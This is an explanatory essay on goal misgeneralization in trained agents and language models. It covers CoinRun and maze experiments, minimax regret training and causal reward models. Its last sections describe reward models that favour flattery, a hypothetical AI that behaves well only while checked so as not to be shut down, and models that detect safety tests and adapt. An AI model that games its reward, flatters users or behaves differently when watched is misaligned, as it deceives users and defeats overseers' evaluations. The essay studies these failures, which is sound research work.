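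No published experiment appears to have tested whether IRM makes an image network's metamers easier to recognize, or its odd-one-out choices more like people's. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run, since the metamer procedure works on almost any network and Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their human judgements. The most informative design would be to train the same network twice, once with environments that vary the background and once with environments that vary the animal's shape, and test whether only the first version becomes more like people on these measures.

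## Agents that learn the wrong goal

Researchers have already run such a comparison on agents that play simple video games. They trained similar agents with and without variation in one feature of the game, then checked what each had learned to pursue. A goal is easier to check than a concept here, because a researcher can move the object an agent should collect and watch where the agent goes.

### The coin and the end of the level

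In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. Only the coin earned a reward, but it was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

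In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a policy that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5%, by running into it. The trained agent's extra 3.6 percentage points may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent, and it earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

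The agent may have learned "go to the wall" rather than "run right", since the two would look the same in training. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible hardly changed them. So the same agent had learned two different substitutes for the coin, both of which fitted the training levels.

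When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of the level was enough to train an agent that collected coins anywhere.

Variation doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

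### Following the wrong leader

Langosco and colleagues designed these levels to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues also found it in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. That agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know in advance. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often joined the agent for part of the time, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

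Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, repeatedly incurring penalties and doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could easily have avoided this, because its inputs included the rewards and penalties it had just received. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so following it had worked as well as visiting the spheres in the right order.

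When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent. They count this as a failure of ability. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent can do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training.

### What reweighting can and can't do

We can treat the levels of CoinRun as environments and look for what is invariant across them. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, reaching the coin always earns the reward, and so does reaching the end. Both relations hold in every level, so both goals pass any test for invariance.

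Reweighting the levels can't change this. Let p be the share of each level in training and w the weight we give it. After reweighting, the average advantage of an agent that pursues the coin over one that runs right is

the sum over all levels of w × p × (reward for pursuing the coin − reward for running right)

The difference in brackets is zero for every level in the training set, and p is zero for every level outside it, so the sum is zero whatever the weights. The 100,000 training levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but every level that could distinguish the two goals was missing.

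Now suppose the coin lies somewhere else in one level in 1,000. If we give each of these exceptions a weight of 999, they make up half of the data, because 1 × 999 equals 999 × 1. Assuming for simplicity that an agent that runs right always misses the coin in the exceptions, the two goals compare as follows:

| | Original mix | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Levels where the coin is not at the end | 0.1% | 50% |
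| Reward earned by pursuing the coin | 100% | 100% |
| Reward earned by running right | 99.9% | 50% |

If we used the two mixes as training environments, IRM would reject the end of the level, because its relation to the reward changes, and keep the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. But ordinary training on the reweighted levels would work too. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so ordinary training favors color. In CoinRun, the coin always predicts the reward at least as well as the end of the level does. They predict it equally well when there are no exceptions, and the coin predicts it slightly better when there are a few. However, a difference of 0.1% may be too small to affect training.

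Reweighting by hand has two practical problems. Someone has to know which levels are exceptions, which requires having thought that the coin's position might matter. And if the training set has only 1,000 levels, a weight of 999 makes the agent play the same exceptional level over and over, so it might memorize a route instead of learning to look for coins.

### An adversary that looks for the exceptions

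Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find the exceptions without naming them. It relies on regret, which for a given level is

the highest reward that any agent could get − the reward this agent gets

An agent that always runs right has no regret in ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the right end, but high regret in levels where the coin is elsewhere. In minimax regret training, a second algorithm, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent ignores the coin, the adversary will keep picking levels where ignoring it leads to high regret.

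Two theorems compare this with ordinary training, which uses a fixed mix of levels. Both assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if some behavior that is ideal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward. In all other levels, any behavior that is ideal for the wrong goal is also ideal for the right one. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in later use. Training seldom finds the best agent, so the theorems assume that it may stop at any agent within ε of the best.

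- **Ordinary training:** if α is no greater than ε, training may stop at an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best possible reward in use.
- **Minimax regret:** if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then its reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

Both proofs are short. An agent with the wrong goal does as well as possible in the ordinary levels and can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is within the tolerance, the training score doesn't rule this agent out. For the other theorem, an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act ideally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most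 ε on average, however the levels are mixed.

Suppose one in 1,000 training levels is distinguishing, every level in later use is distinguishing, C is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.01. Ordinary training could produce an agent that loses more than half of the available reward in use. An agent trained to within the same tolerance of minimax regret would lose at most 1%. The theorem about ordinary training shows only that a bad agent could pass training, not how likely this is.

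Minimax regret is closely related to invariance. An invariant predictor is the best in every environment among predictors that use the same features. Having no regret is a stricter condition, because the agent must do as well in every level as any agent could. No rule could meet that condition in Colored MNIST, where the best rule follows color in the training environments and does the opposite in the test environment. An agent can meet it in these games because it sees the whole level and the reward has no noise. The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters.

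### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in three maze games in which a mouse is the agent:

- The mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner.
- The mouse has to find cheese that usually sits on a dish.
- The mouse collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with them. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

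They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless this share reached about 10% in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. In the CoinRun experiment 2% had been enough, but Langosco and colleagues hadn't tried smaller shares.

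The simpler adversary kept a store of high-regret levels and replayed them. In the corner game, it prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing. A stronger adversary also made edited copies of stored levels. When the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they calculated by solving each maze, it prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

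Longer training can partly substitute for an adversary. In the dish game, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training worked less well than 200 million steps with most of the adversaries.

The results when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels support the argument about missing cases. In the main experiments, edits could move a wall or the mouse but not the cheese, so they never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and the adversary failed. When the researchers allowed edits that put the cheese anywhere, the adversary succeeded. It could supply the missing case because a person had written an edit that moves the cheese.

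The results also depended on how prominent the wrong target was in the agent's input, which consists of several grids. In the main experiments, the dish appeared in six grids and the cheese in only one. When the dish also appeared in only one, all the methods were fairly robust, even when exceptions were rare. Showing the dish in more grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for it, but had little effect on the adversarial methods.

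In practice, the adversary has to estimate the highest reward the agent could have achieved on a level. One method uses the highest reward seen on that level during training, then subtracts the agent's current average to estimate the regret. In the key game, an agent seldom does well in a distinguishing level by luck, because chests are rare there. The estimate of the best possible reward was therefore too low, so the estimated regret was small, and training with the stronger adversary did worse than ordinary training.

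Picking the levels with the lowest reward would avoid this estimate, but it creates a worse problem. When the researchers tried it in the corner game, usually about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned very little from these mazes and did badly everywhere.

The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. The system might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever she prefers. An adversary could expose this mistake only if its simulated social lives included pandemics. Any training period has more fixed features of this kind than anyone could list.

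### Who says what the goal was

Minimax regret training needs a reward that is correct in the exceptional levels too, but sometimes nobody has decided what that reward should be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines, since choosing the gem would be correct if the designers had wanted yellow things.

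Neither an adversary nor invariance can settle this. An adversary can't calculate regret until someone specifies whether the line or the gem earns the reward. Invariance doesn't favor color or shape, because both were equally stable in training. Adding mazes with red lines would favor shape only if someone had decided to reward reaching those lines.

Armstrong and colleagues make this decision a separate step. Their company, Aligned AI, has a proprietary algorithm that works roughly as follows in CoinRun:

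1. Learn from the original levels which situations earn a reward.
2. Explore 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward there.
3. Use these levels to form two different hypotheses about the reward that both fit the original levels. In the experiment, one matched getting the coin and the other matched reaching the end.
4. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and ask which one is right.
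5. Train further on levels of the new kind, using the chosen hypothesis as the reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. Another version, which never asked a person and pursued the average of the two hypotheses, got it in 65.4%. The unlabeled levels supplied the missing cases, which were enough to identify two candidate goals but not to determine which one people meant. One answer from a person settled that, but only because the algorithm had narrowed the question to two options. A goal like "be helpful" would leave many more options.

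### Does scale remove the problem?

These agents are tiny, and a large model trained on much of the internet has seen far more variation than they have. David Krueger, who co-authored the CoinRun and minimax regret papers and also worked on REx, has long doubted that general progress in machine learning will solve the problem. In *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), he argues that high benchmark scores are often good evidence of what a system can do but not of whether it does what its users intend. Networks tend to solve tasks using features very different from the ones people notice, and he considers this a major reason they do badly on unfamiliar data.

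The same worry applies to large-scale training. Developers train language models mostly by minimizing average error on a huge, fixed collection of data. If the data leave out some cause, the best average prediction can depend on where the data came from. Suppose people use umbrellas for both rain and shade, and on days when umbrellas are up, traffic is slow 80% of the time if it's rainy and 30% if it's sunny. The data record umbrellas and traffic but not the weather. The chance of slow traffic on an umbrella day is then 75% in a city where 90% of those days are rainy, and 40% in a city where only 20% are. Like the model trained on X-rays from two hospitals, a model trained on both cities would predict a figure in between, and more data from the same cities wouldn't correct it.

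Such a model might still be useful for prediction. Using it to choose actions would be more harmful, because taking away people's umbrellas wouldn't clear the roads. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then use them as agents, whose actions can create situations that the training data never contained. On this argument, unreliable correlations are more likely to stop a model from reasoning with human concepts than from being highly capable.

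One reply is that real text seldom leaves out the weather so completely. A large model can often work out from context which city a passage describes, or that it was raining. Its training text also includes a great deal about causes, including explanations of why correlation isn't causation. People also learn most of their science from books, and few run controlled experiments. Even early large language models could solve math word problems that their developers hadn't specifically trained them on, and tools such as calculators would make them more reliable. On this view, scale and tools together should make large models robust in the way the small agents were not.

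Skeptics answered that a model can do well on one set of math problems without doing math robustly. They were more optimistic about models with tools, but a tool corrects a model's answers and may leave its internal reasoning unchanged. A model could correctly explain that umbrellas don't slow traffic and still rely on the presence of umbrellas when making a decision.

By late 2026, the reply has held up very well as a claim about ability. AI systems with tools such as proof checkers now solve research problems in mathematics, so word problems are no longer a serious test. The reply has held up less well as a claim about goals. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing,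 show that they sometimes don't. Unreliable correlations may not have caused these incidents, but the incidents do show that an agent can be very capable without reliably doing what its developers intended. The agent that followed the wrong leader was an example of this on a much smaller scale.

### Reward models and named nuisances

In CoinRun, the designers know exactly what earns a reward. With language models, the reward often comes from people's preferences, which can make it hard to tell whether a bad answer reflects a misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Developers may have trained it on so few harmful requests that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first,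 so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model had learned what they rewarded.

Developers usually use such ratings to train a reward model. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If raters tended to choose longer answers because those were more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may learn to pad its answers. The models can learn to favor flattery in the same way. Length and flattery then correspond to the end of the level in CoinRun.

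*Beyond Reward Hacking: Causal Rewards for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies invariance to this problem. The method aims for a reward model whose score would stay the same if only an irrelevant property of the answer changed, such as its length or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In experiments on artificial and real data, it reduced the reward model's reliance on correlations with these properties.

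This method differs from IRM, which has to identify unstable features from differences between environments. Here, a person decides in advance that length is a nuisance and builds in the invariance, much as a researcher who turns training photographs gray has decided that color doesn't matter. This is a sensible use of human knowledge, but the method can't identify a nuisance that nobody has thought of.

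Deciding what counts as a nuisance can also be hard. One way to make scores independent of length is to group answers by length and penalize the reward model if short and long answers get different scores overall. If long answers are more accurate on average, this penalty also removes some of the reward for accuracy. Length can also matter in itself, since someone who asks for one sentence doesn't want a page. Praise is harder still, because "This is an excellent essay" is flattery if the essay is poor and honest feedback if it is good. A reward model that ignored praise would miss the difference.

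In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The method then creates pairs of answers that differ in one of these qualities and trains the reward model to prefer the better answer. It also creates pairs that differ mainly in other ways and trains the reward model to treat them as ties. Reward models trained this way did better than standard ones on a common benchmark.

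An advantage of this method is that nobody has to list the nuisances, because anything left off the list of qualities counts as one. But the list still depends on the language model's judgement about what matters. If the language model left out kindness, the reward model would learn to treat a kind answer and a cold one as equally good. The list may well be close to what most raters would say, because the language model was trained on text about what a great many people value. Confirming this would require asking the raters, because a reward model could be invariant to everything off the list even if the list were wrong.

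### Models that can recognize a test

All of these methods rest on the inference that an agent that pursues the intended goal across many varied environments in training and testing will probably also pursue it in later use. This inference is weaker if the system can tell when it is being tested.

Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal, but behaves well for as long as its developers are checking, so that they don't shut it down. The two act identically throughout training, so no reweighting of the training environments would separate them. "Do the task" and "do the task when someone is checking" coincide in every training environment, just as the coin and the end of the level did.

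Designers who suspect that the coin's position matters can build levels with the coin elsewhere. The missing case, a situation that the model classifies as unobserved, is harder to supply. If the model can detect tests, building more of them never produces such a case. The minimax regret guarantee doesn't help either, because it covers only situations that the adversary can produce, and real use isn't one of them if the model can distinguish it from every simulation.

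There is growing evidence that current models consider whether they are being tested. AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes a similar finding from OpenAI, which calls the ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness". If a model changes its behavior once it has spotted a test, its results are a poor guide to how it will treat ordinary users.

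As a rough illustration, suppose a model with the wrong goal would misbehave in 1% of test environments if it took them all to be real. It would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 independent tests without misbehaving, so a clean record would be strong evidence against the wrong goal. Now suppose it recognizes 96% of the tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 0.04% of tests and have about an 82% chance of a clean record, so such a record would be very weak evidence against the wrong goal.

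The 96% figure doesn't establish that anything like this is happening. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without knowing that it is, and it can notice a test without behaving differently. If a model suspected a test just as often in real use, it couldn't tell the two apart, and its suspicion might even make it behave well everywhere. The relevant measures are how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than in real use, and whether its behavior changes when it suspects one.

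Developers can make tests harder to recognize, for instance by making the data and the responses from software tools more realistic, since inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested. They can also monitor models in real use, the one place where the missing cases are certain to occur, usually by having another AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of AI systems that make this kind of monitoring possible. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.
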